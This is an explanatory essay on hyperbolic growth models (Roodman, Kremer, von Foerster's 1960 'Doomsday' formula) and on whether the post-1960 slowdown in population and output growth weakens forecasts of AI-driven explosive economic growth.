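# Does the end of accelerating world growth around 1960 undermine forecasts that AI will speed up growth?

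## What is hyperbolic growth, and which AI forecasts depend on it?

The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year. Some forecasters think sufficiently capable AI could raise that rate to 30% or more before the end of this century. They base this partly on estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, which suggest that world population and output grew faster as they got larger, so that an economy that once took thousands of years to double came to double within a generation. In the twentieth century, birth rates fell, population growth slowed, and the growth rate of output stopped rising. Critics argue that this undermines any forecast based on the earlier pattern.

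Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. The frontier is the country or countries with the highest technology and output per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. The two can grow at quite different rates, because GWP rises not only when the frontier advances but also when population grows and when poorer countries adopt techniques that richer ones already use. China's long boom, for example, added a great deal to GWP but did little to advance the frontier.

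### The growth equation

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year, which means that its doubling time never changes. At 3% a year an economy doubles about every 23 years, however big it is. Growth is superexponential when the percentage itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is a particular kind of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level:

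growth rate = s × level^B

The constant s scales the growth rate, and the scale exponent B sets how strongly that rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, size has no effect and the economy grows exponentially at rate s. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Scott Alexander's blog post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) gives a toy version. The population starts at 100 million in the year 1 and takes a thousand years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. It reaches 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the year 2000. This is the case B = 1. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the previous one, so growth accelerates more slowly, but infinitely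 many doublings still fit into a finite time.

The date of the end follows from the equation in a few lines. Write y for the level and g for today's growth rate. The equation says that y increases each year by s × y^(1+B). Now follow y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule it falls at a constant speed, s × B per year, so it reaches zero after y^(−B) / (s × B) years, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Since s × y^B is just today's growth rate, the waiting time simplifies:

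years to the singularity = 1 / (B × g)

At 3% growth, that gives about 33 years for B = 1, about 61 years for B = 0.55, and no date for B = 0.

A hyperbolic growth model predicts infinite output at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. The model must have failed by then because something it leaves out has started to matter. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) suggests some candidates, including the time inventions take to spread and the depletion of natural resources. Not all superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output, output grows ever faster but stays finite at every moment.

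David Roodman did this work as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds random shocks to the equation and fits it to GWP since 10,000 BCE. Its preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had used the equation in 1960 to project an infinite population in 2026.

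*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) tests the claim that the growth rate has been roughly proportional to output, which means B = 1. In the discussion beneath that post, Roodman objected that the interesting question is whether B exceeds 0, since any positive value still produces a singularity. He is right about the algebra. Evidence against B = 1 changes the predicted date of the singularity, perhaps by a lot, but does not rule out accelerating growth.

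The impossibility of infinite output does not refute forecasts of explosive growth, because they do not require growth to reach the singularity. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years. China, by comparison, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. On a hyperbolic curve with growth now at 3% and B equal to 1, growth reaches 30% after 30 years, when output is 10 times today's. If B is 0.55, it takes about 55 years, and output by then is about 66 times today's.

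### Two records that disagree

Roodman built his series for the world economy by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year to get $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 the figure is $73.6 trillion. The growth rates below, calculated from his series, show why someone might fit a hyperbolic curve to the world economy.

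| Period | Average GWP growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | about 15,000 years |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035% | about 2,000 years |
| 1000–500 BCE | 0.14% | about 480 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | about 1,600 years |
| 1400–1500 | 0.37% | about 190 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | about 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | about 33 years |
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | about 15 years |

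The growth rate did not rise smoothly. Growth was slower in the first millennium CE than in the centuries before it, and in this series GWP did not grow in the thirteenth century and shrank in the fourteenth. Over the whole span, though, the growth rate rose about a thousandfold, and each tenfold increase took less time than the last. Davidson notes that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Naively extending that trend would bring growth to 30% in a few decades.

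Davidson dates the three marks to 5000 BCE, 1400 and shortly after 1900. The last date looks too early, because in Roodman's figures growth averaged about 2.2% a year between 1913 and 1940 and passed 3% only after 1950. Critics say the acceleration ended around 1960, so on the corrected date growth had been above 3% for only about a decade by then.

The record of modern growth is shorter than the long-run record but much better measured. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, interrupted significantly only by the Great Depression, and Roodman's own figure is 1.7% a year since 1820. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is close to a straight line. Extending the line to 2100 gives 2% a year, plus a little for population growth and for countries still catching up. Most economists seem to reason this way. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find,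 the experts' average forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that the rate would stay below 5%. Davidson notes that the survey showed them growth data only for 1900 to 2000 and did not prompt them to think about AI.

Roodman's fit puts the median date of the singularity at 2047, 28 years after his data ended in 2019. With B = 0.55, the growth equation implies that a singularity 28 years away requires growth of about 6.5% a year, but actual growth over the 2010s was about 3.5%. His curve passes close to the actual level of world output in 2019 but implies nearly twice the actual growth rate. Starting from 3.5% growth, the same exponent gives a wait of about 52 years.

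### Four arguments for an AI acceleration

The crudest way to forecast explosive growth is to extend the historical curve. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of growth above 30% and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The model does not include AI, which Roodman introduces afterwards as the most plausible way for growth to explode if the long pattern resumes. This argument relies on the whole historical record, including ancient estimates, and assumes that the pattern still holds.

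A more careful argument explains the pattern by an ideas feedback loop. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson thinks the loop broke around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. But an economy can spend its output on building AI systems, and if those systems could do research as people do, they might make up for the missing people. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays, which argue that this century may decide humanity's long-run future, also use the loop. He has since conceded, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, that the past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The argument assumes that the loop drove the earlier acceleration and that AI can restore it.

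Other economists derive fast growth without using data from ancient history. They take models designed for the steady growth of the last century and change one assumption, so that machines can replace workers very effectively. In the ordinary version of these models, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains. Davidson's example is a world that keeps making laptops until nobody is left to use the next one. If AI can also do the user's work, that limit weakens or disappears, and output invested in machines yields more output to invest. Explosive growth often requires that some quantity of machinery, perhaps a very large one, could fully make up for the loss of any worker. The argument also relies on automation spreading quickly across nearly all kinds of work.

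Davidson calls his remaining argument the "ignorance story". He argues that growth has changed by large factors before, that nobody understands very well why, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short to rule out another change. This argument relies on little more than the industrial revolution having happened.

Davidson's own forecast relies mostly on the feedback loop and on the models in which machines replace labour. He puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, based on a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. He began the work to check the estimates of a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, who had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20–30% a year and had put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Her estimates would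 have to be rejected if economics gave strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, but Davidson concluded that it did not.

### The objection

Alexander argues that forecasts of an economic singularity in the early twenty-first century extended a trend in output that depended on a population trend, and the population trend has ended. In this account, output depends on population and productivity, and productivity depends on technology, which depends on how many people there are to invent it. Population grew hyperbolically until about 1960, then stopped doing so because people began to have fewer children than their resources could support. Growth in output stopped accelerating at about the same time.

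The theory that made the hyperbolic curve believable also implies that growth should stop accelerating once extra output no longer produces extra people, and that is what happened around 1960. This makes the slowdown harder to dismiss as another lull, such as the one in the fourteenth century, after which the world economy caught up with the curve. Forecasters who accept the theory have to accept that the mechanism behind the acceleration has stopped working, while those who reject it have only a fitted curve, which the best-measured data in the series have been falling short of for decades.

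This affects the four arguments to different degrees. It most weakens the argument that extends the historical curve, which has nothing to replace the missing population growth. The feedback-loop argument rests on the same explanation of past growth that critics use, so that explanation can hardly refute it. But the explanation does remove any presumption that the loop is operating now, so the argument depends on what AI can do. Models in which machines replace labour don't rely on growth before 1900. A century of automation without faster growth is a bigger problem for them than any change in birth rates. The ignorance story is almost unaffected, but it claims very little, since it gives no date and no reason to single out AI as the cause.

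## When did the acceleration stop, and in which figures?

None of the main series changed course in exactly 1960, the year critics usually give for the end of accelerating growth. Fertility in the richest countries began to fall around 1880. Output per person at the frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and that of world output peaked before 1973, so 1960 is a rough date for these two peaks.

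### Four breaks over ninety years

Davidson's date for the fall in fertility is approximate, since French couples had begun to have smaller families about a century earlier. World population growth kept speeding up for eighty years after Davidson's date, because death rates in poorer countries fell long before birth rates did.

| Period | World population, growth per year | World output (GWP), growth per year | US output per person, growth per year |
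|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1973–2001 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 2019–2024 | 0.9% | about 2.8% | about 1.8% |

The figures up to 2001 come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates much of this literature uses. The 2000–2019 figure for world output is derived from Roodman's finding that output doubled over those years. The other recent figures are based on United Nations, International Monetary Fund and US national statistics. The last row includes the pandemic, which lowers its figures slightly.

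The US column has no upward trend. Growth averaged 1.9% a year from 1913 to 1973, barely more than in the decades before 1913. It was faster after the Second World War, at 2.5% a year, but that followed a depression and a war. By 1960, anyone looking only at the frontier economy would have had good reason to say that growth had not accelerated for half a century.

World population growth accelerated until the 1960s and then slowed. Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968 and notes that the rate has since halved. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026) cites a peak of 2.3% in 1963. The figures probably differ because China's famine of 1959–61 and the surge of births after it make growth in the early 1960s hard to measure.

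World output grew fastest in 1950–1973 and has not returned to that pace. Its growth rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in 2000–2019, and slower population growth accounts for more than half of that drop. Growth in world output per person fell from about 2.9% a year in 1950–1973 to 1.4% in 1973–2001, then partly recovered, to about 2.4% in 2001–2019, as China and other poorer countries caught up.

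Output even had a doomsday of its own. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973 with this curve:

world output = C / (2005.56 − year)²

C is a constant, and the curve reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. Its growth rate is 2 / (2005.56 − year), which rises with the square root of output. The scale exponent B is therefore 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. The curve implies growth of 4.4% in 1960, compared with 4.6% for the 1950s in Roodman's series. For 1973 it implies 6.1%, about twice the world economy's average growth rate from then until 2001. Korotayev and Malkov report that the curve explains more than 99% of the variation in output, but their sample ends in 1973, the year the pattern ended.

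Population growth will probably keep slowing. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 6% lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. John Wilmoth, the head of the UN's Population Division, put the probability of a peak within the century at about 80%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). These are still the UN's latest projections because budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

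Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056, according to a Russian news report, APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). They also think the world's birth rate has probably already dropped below the level that keeps a population constant.

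### Friday, 13 November 2026

In most animal populations, growth slows as numbers rise, because individuals compete for the same food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. At the extreme, humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. The growth rate should then rise with the size of the population, and they wrote the relationship as follows:

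growth rate of population = a × N^(1/k)

N is the number of people, and a and k are constants to estimate from data. The authors used 24 estimates of world population, running from about the start of the Common Era to 1958. Their value for k was 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population, with a scale exponent of about 1.01. Solving the equation gives a formula for the total:

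population = 180 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In von Foerster's formula, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87. That falls on 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The estimate was not precise enough to pick out a day, and the choice of date was a joke.

It is harder to say how much else was a joke. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria before he became a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors wrote that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death" but "will be squeezed to death". The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that an earlier version had people choking instead. When the journal *Science* sent von Foerster a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply before learning that the letter was itself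 a joke.

Despite its theatrical presentation, the paper made a serious proposal. Since nobody would want to shorten lives, it proposed that people cooperate to halve the world's birth rate. It also described a "people-stat" that would hold the population at a chosen level, without saying whether this would rely on birth control or coercion.

Critics treated the formula as a forecast and attacked it. In letters to *Science*, they called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Each doubling on the 1960 curve takes about half the time left before it reaches infinity, so the curve passes that limit around May 2025. The objection is correct about the curve's last year and a half but doesn't apply to the decades before. Two years after the article, Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the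 forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

Dorn was wrong about that. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. He found that it consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

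The formula gives more than 200 billion people on New Year's Day 2026 and about 2 trillion a month before it reaches infinity. The actual population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion, and women had an average of about 2.2 children each, down from four in the mid-1970s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The birth rate was slightly under half its 1960 level, which is the cut von Foerster and his co-authors had asked for, though it happened without a people-stat.

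### Did the formula fail in 1961 or in 1993?

Alexander writes that the formula held through 1960 and that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961. MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the failure to around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the formula's prediction in 1994. These dates are about a third of a century apart because a population's growth rate can fall below the curve's long before its total does.

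The formula implies a growth rate of about 1 / (2026.87 − year). The table compares that rate and the formula's population total with UN estimates. Actual growth is the average over the ten years centred on each date, which smooths out events such as the Chinese famine.

| Year | Growth implied by the formula | Actual growth | Population on the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
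| 1975 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1995 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 5.8 billion | 5.8 billion |
| 2000 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 14.6% | 1.0% | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

In 1960 world population was larger than the formula gives and was growing faster than the formula implies. By 1975 the total was about 13% above the formula's figure. Growth then fell below the implied rate, but the total stayed above the formula's figure for almost twenty more years, so the forecast looked excellent to anyone who checked only the total. Stuart Umpleby, a cyberneticist who followed the forecast for decades, published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science* in 1987, about twelve years after growth had fallen below the implied rate.

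The year 1961 doesn't match either test. The growth rate did stop rising in the 1960s, which is probably the sense in which Alexander's date is roughly right. The answer also depends on the choice of hyperbola. Korotayev and Malkov fitted theirs to population from AD 1 to 1973, and it reaches its singularity in 2014. In the late 1960s, actual growth fell below the rate that curve implies, which agrees with their statement that population began to diverge from it in that decade.

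The growth rate is a better test of the wider argument than the total, because the forecasts are about whether growth will speed up. Growth rates already showed signs in the 1970s that the acceleration had ended. The total responds later, so a forecaster who waits for it to fall below the curve can go on believing in an acceleration for two decades after it has ended.

### A hyperbola only since 1700

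A newer fit gives different dates for the start and end of hyperbolic growth. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots one divided by the population, so that a hyperbola appears as a straight line falling to zero at the singularity.

Yakovenko finds a straight line of this kind only from about 1700. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially and doubled roughly every 1,900 years. After that, growth slowly sped up. In the equation he fits to the whole period before 1700, the growth rate is the sum of a constant and a term proportional to population, and the second term overtakes the first only in about 1191. If population had kept following this equation, there would be about 0.8 billion people today and the singularity would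 come in 3130. Around 1700, the yearly increase in population became about four times as large as the older curve implies, and the new path pointed to a singularity in 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

If he is right, the formula that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to two thousand years describes only about three hundred of them, which weakens any claim that hyperbolic growth is a law of human history. Growth was already rising with population before 1700, but much more weakly. The early part of the fit also relies on very rough estimates of ancient populations.

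Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000, which is the less convincing part of his paper. His fitted curve gives about 3.5 billion people in 1960, when there were about 3.0 billion, and about 8.5 billion in 2000, when there were 6.2 billion. The gap existed well before 2000, but it is hard to see on his plot because he plots one divided by population, which is much smaller for a few billion people than it was in 1700.

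He avoids the infinity by adding a term that makes the curve peak at 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN's population estimate is already higher, although the World Bank data he used run slightly lower. His curve implies growth of about 0.4% a year in 2026, about half the actual rate. Population will almost certainly peak after 2030.

### Alexander's graph

Alexander helped bring this history to people who think about AI by moving the argument from population to output. His central graph plots the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, with both scales logarithmic. Until around 1960, the points fall close to a straight line heading for a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. After that, they leave the line and doubling times stop shrinking.

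He claims that the line was remarkably stable, so that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England, given the data up to his own day, would have predicted that it would reach infinity in the early twenty-first century, or at worst a century or two away from it. Other fits do not support this. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE, extending the trend since the beginning of farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. When Roodman starts his model in 10,000 BCE, the median date of the explosion is 1527, and Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 gives 3130. All of these fits show acceleration, but the dates they project differ by centuries.

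Ending the horizontal axis at 2020 also makes the break look sharper, because the logarithmic scale spreads out the most recent decades. With an end date of 2050 or 2100, the last points bunch together and a straight line passes much closer to them. But the break is not just a product of the axis. The same pattern appeared when the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose ideas Alexander drew on, plotted doubling times against the size of the economy, a plot that needs no end date.

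Alexander's second graph shows doubling times for income per person, which he says also stop shrinking around 1960. He calls the graph sketchy. Before 1650 incomes went up and down without much trend, and he included only the rises. The US figures since 1870 are far better and show no acceleration for most of the century before 1960.

This is awkward for Alexander's explanation, because if world population set the pace of invention, growth at the frontier should have kept accelerating until the 1960s, as world population growth did. Alexander answers that most new technology comes from a few advanced countries, whose populations stabilised "a little earlier" than the world's. That is reasonable, but it means world population is the wrong series for dating the break. The acceleration that matters for technology ended at the frontier around 1900, and growth there has then gone about 120 years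 without accelerating, instead of sixty.

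## Why did more people once mean faster growth, and what did falling fertility change?

The usual explanation for accelerating growth starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Any number of farmers can use the design of a plough, while the plough itself is a rival good that only one farmer can use at a time. Working out a design also costs the same however many people use it, a point that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, takes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer.

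Suppose someone spends a year designing a better ox yoke that raises each farmer's output by 1%. In a valley of 100 farmers, the yearly gain equals one farmer's output. In a country of 10 million farmers, it equals the output of 100,000, though the yoke was no harder to invent. The country also has far more people who might come up with the next improvement.

Production has increasing returns because ideas can be shared. If a farming village's land, people and tools were all duplicated to make a second village, the two together would produce twice as much as one, and the second could use the first's ideas. So doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, and improving the ideas as well more than doubles it.

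Real villages can't copy their land, and more people on the same land produce less each. Accelerating growth therefore depends on whether better ideas raise output per person by more than crowding lowers it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out the condition for this in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999; journal version 2001). The nonrivalry of ideas has to be strong enough that ideas and people together show increasing returns even with a fixed amount of land.

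### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer's model has three assumptions. The first concerns output, which depends on the level of technology (A), the number of people (P) and a fixed amount of land. If land accounts for a third of output, a share that Kremer calls generous, and we set the amount of land to 1, then:

output = A × P^(2/3)

Dividing by P gives income per person:

income per person = A / P^(1/3)

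If the population doubles and technology stays the same, income per person falls by about a fifth.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows when people have more than they need to live on and shrinks when they have less. Kremer's simplest version has population adjust at once, so that income always stays at a subsistence level, m. Setting income per person equal to m gives the number of people that a given technology can support:

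P = (A / m)^3

If technology doubles, the world ends up with eight times as many people, who are no better off than before. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology.

The third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. If each invention raises technology by a constant percentage, then:

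growth rate of technology = g × P

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Since population grows three times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = 3g × P

This is the growth equation with a scale exponent B of 1. Because income per person does not change, world output grows at the same rate as population and follows the same curve.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 estimates of world population since one million BCE. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people. That slope gives growth of about 0.002% a year at 4 million people, his figure for 10,000 BCE. It gives 1.6% at the 3 billion of 1960, compared with an actual 2.0% over the 1960s, and 4.3% at today's 8.3 billion, nearly five times the real rate. The earlier part of the fit is unreliable because the ancient population figures are poor.

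Kremer applies the equation to everyone who can share ideas, which over thousands of years means most of the world. It is therefore consistent with the largest countries often having been poor. Belgium is rich despite its small population because it can use technology that other countries invented. Kremer also allows for poverty making people less inventive. A baby boom might then slow invention by making everyone poorer, but population growth in his model follows from better technology and leaves incomes unchanged.

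Ronald Lee, a demographer, had published a similar model in 1988. He drew on Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt better farming methods when crowding forces them to. In Lee's model, people invent out of necessity, whereas in Kremer's, a larger population invents more because it has more potential inventors. Kremer objects that if hardship drove invention, people should have invented less as they grew richer, but over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. This objection is strong for the last few centuries but weaker for the period before about 1500, because incomes hardly rose then and population data alone are not enough to distinguish the two accounts.

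### Five regions separated by rising seas

Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on the world population series. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between regions. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions began with more people and should have advanced faster. Nobody knows the starting populations, so Kremer used land area instead.

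| Region | Land area (million km²) | Technology around 1500 | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | The most advanced | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | Hunting and gathering | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
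| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | Inhabitants had died out | 0 | not given |

The regions' technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their land area. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. Adding Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

Those odds overstate the evidence, because a large region has advantages besides its people. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) explains the same ranking by the wild plants and animals that each region happened to have. Of the 14 large mammal species that people domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 came from Eurasia. South America had one, the ancestor of the llama, and Australia had none. Eurasia also had most of the wild grasses with large seeds. A region with wheat, cattle and horses would have had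 more food, more people and better technology even if the extra people had never contributed an idea. Since larger regions also tend to have more species, ranking five regions by land area cannot distinguish Diamond's explanation from Kremer's.

Tasmania's small range of tools is harder to explain by the species available there, because neither the Tasmanians nor the mainland Australians farmed. The Tasmanians had far fewer tools than the mainlanders, and they stopped making bone tools that their ancestors had made. Diamond himself, in a 1993 article that Kremer cites, attributed this to Tasmania's small population of between about 1,200 and 5,000 people. This is good evidence that a very small group can struggle to keep its skills, but weak evidence that the world invented things twice as fast with 200 million people as with 100 million.

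Kremer's model also gets the population densities wrong. It matches the Old World's actual density in 1500 only if people were more than six times as inventive as the world series suggests, and even then it gives the Americas about a sixth of their actual density. Kremer suggests several reasons, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BCE is too low, that land quality varies, and that little technology crossed the Sahara although he counts the Old World as one region. Any of these could be right. The test supports a link between population and technology, but it does not show that the link was proportional.

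### When extra output no longer brings extra people

In Kremer's model, every input except land increases when output increases, because more output feeds more people, who supply both labour and ideas. Davidson calls these inputs accumulable and argues that growth accelerated because there were increasing returns to all of them together. Labour stopped being accumulable once richer families began having fewer children.

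A round-number example shows how much difference this makes. In this example, ideas get harder to find, so technology doubles only when research effort quadruples, and doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 41%. In the farming economy, people account for two-thirds of output and land for one-third. In the modern economy, machines account for the third that land did, and laboratories use people and machines in the same proportions as the rest of the economy. Doubling output in each economy then shows how much output the extra resources can produce.

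| | Farming economy | Modern economy |
|---|---|---|
| What the extra output adds | Twice as many people | Twice as many machines, same number of people |
| Direct effect on output | × 1.59 | × 1.26 |
| Research effort | × 2 | × 1.26 |
| Effect of research on technology | × 1.41 | × 1.12 |
| Combined effect on output | × 2.24 | × 1.41 |

In the farming economy, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling, so growth speeds up. In the modern economy, a doubling leads to a rise of only 41%, which leads to a rise of 19%, and so on until the effect dies away. Capital and technology still reinforce each other, but not strongly enough to keep growth going by themselves.

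Modern growth continues because research effort grows for other reasons. The population has kept rising, and a larger share of it works in research. In the example, if research effort grows by 2% a year, technology grows by 1% a year for as long as research effort keeps growing at that pace. The result is steady growth, which frontier economies have had since about 1900.

Falling fertility would not have ended the acceleration by itself. In the simple version of Kremer's model, ideas never get harder to find, so a constant population improves technology by the same percentage every year, and a growing population makes growth faster. World population has risen about fivefold since 1900, so under this version growth at the frontier should also have risen about fivefold, but it has stayed near 2%.

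Ideas getting harder to find isn't enough to end acceleration either. In the farming column they do get harder to find, and growth still accelerates. Kremer gives an example in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The scale exponent drops from 1 to about two-thirds, not far from Roodman's estimate of 0.55, and growth is still hyperbolic. Acceleration ends when population no longer rises with output and research has become hard enough that machines can't make up for the missing people. In the example, machines could make up for them only if doubling research effort raised technology more than fourfold.

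So critics who blame the end of the acceleration on birth rates also rely on a second claim. That claim has independent support, since the number of researchers has grown exponentially for decades without economic growth speeding up.

### Three models of falling births

Kremer's simple model gives no reason for people to have fewer children as they get richer. His extended version first drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately. While the population is small, technology improves slowly and births easily keep up, so income stays near subsistence. As the population grows, technology improves faster, and population can keep pace only if incomes rise a little. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise well above subsistence.

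With the slope that Kremer estimated, population would have to grow by 2% a year to stay on the trend once there were about 4 billion people. That is close to the fastest world population growth ever recorded, and the world reached 4 billion in the mid-1970s, a few years after population growth peaked. But population growth eventually falls in the extended model only because Kremer assumes that it declines with income once income is high. He cites studies that found this pattern and gives several possible reasons for it, such as the higher value of parents' time when wages rise.

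Galor and Weil (1999), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, tried instead to derive the fall in fertility. In their model, faster technical change causes it. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. As methods change faster, parents' knowledge goes out of date and schooling becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Better-educated workers then improve technology faster, which makes schooling even more valuable.

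A growing population sets this off, because more people means faster technical change. At first the extra income also allows poor families to have more children, so population growth rises before it falls. Galor and Weil point out that population growth accounted for about two-thirds of western Europe's output growth between 1500 and 1820, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and only 20% between 1929 and 1990. In England, annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906.

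The timing of fertility decline across countries fits Galor and Weil slightly better than Kremer. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, although Germany was much poorer, so income alone can hardly have triggered the decline. France fits neither account well, because births began falling there much earlier, when it was neither the richest country in Europe nor the most industrially advanced.

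In Jones's model, parents divide their time between working and raising children. When wages are barely enough to live on, a rise lets parents afford more food and more children. When wages are high, each hour spent on children means giving up a lot of consumption, so parents choose to work more. Death rates also fall as people get richer. Population growth therefore rises with income at first and later falls. Jones set the strength of the effect on births by fitting the model to six pairs of figures for income and population growth, three of which were his own rough guesses.

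The three models disagree about what happens to growth afterwards.

| Model | Why births fall | What happens to growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer, extended version | Higher income, by assumption | Settles at a steady rate if ideas get harder to find and population keeps growing steadily |
| Galor and Weil | Faster technical change makes schooling more valuable | Steady if population stops growing, but still rising if population grows |
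| Jones | Higher wages make time with children more costly | Peaks, then drifts down towards zero as population growth stops |

Only one of these outcomes matches the frontier, which has had steady growth with a growing population. In Galor and Weil's model, growth should have kept accelerating through the twentieth century, because the population was still increasing. Their account of why births fell can still be right, but it explains the end of the acceleration only if we also assume that ideas get harder to find.

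### Is this a patch made after the fact?

Kremer, Jones, and Galor and Weil built these models about two decades before Roodman and Davidson made their forecasts, so they were not trying to defend or refute a prediction about AI. But they all knew that fertility had fallen, and anyone can adjust a theory to fit a known event. Kremer assumed the fall, Jones fitted his model to it, and Galor and Weil chose assumptions that would produce it.

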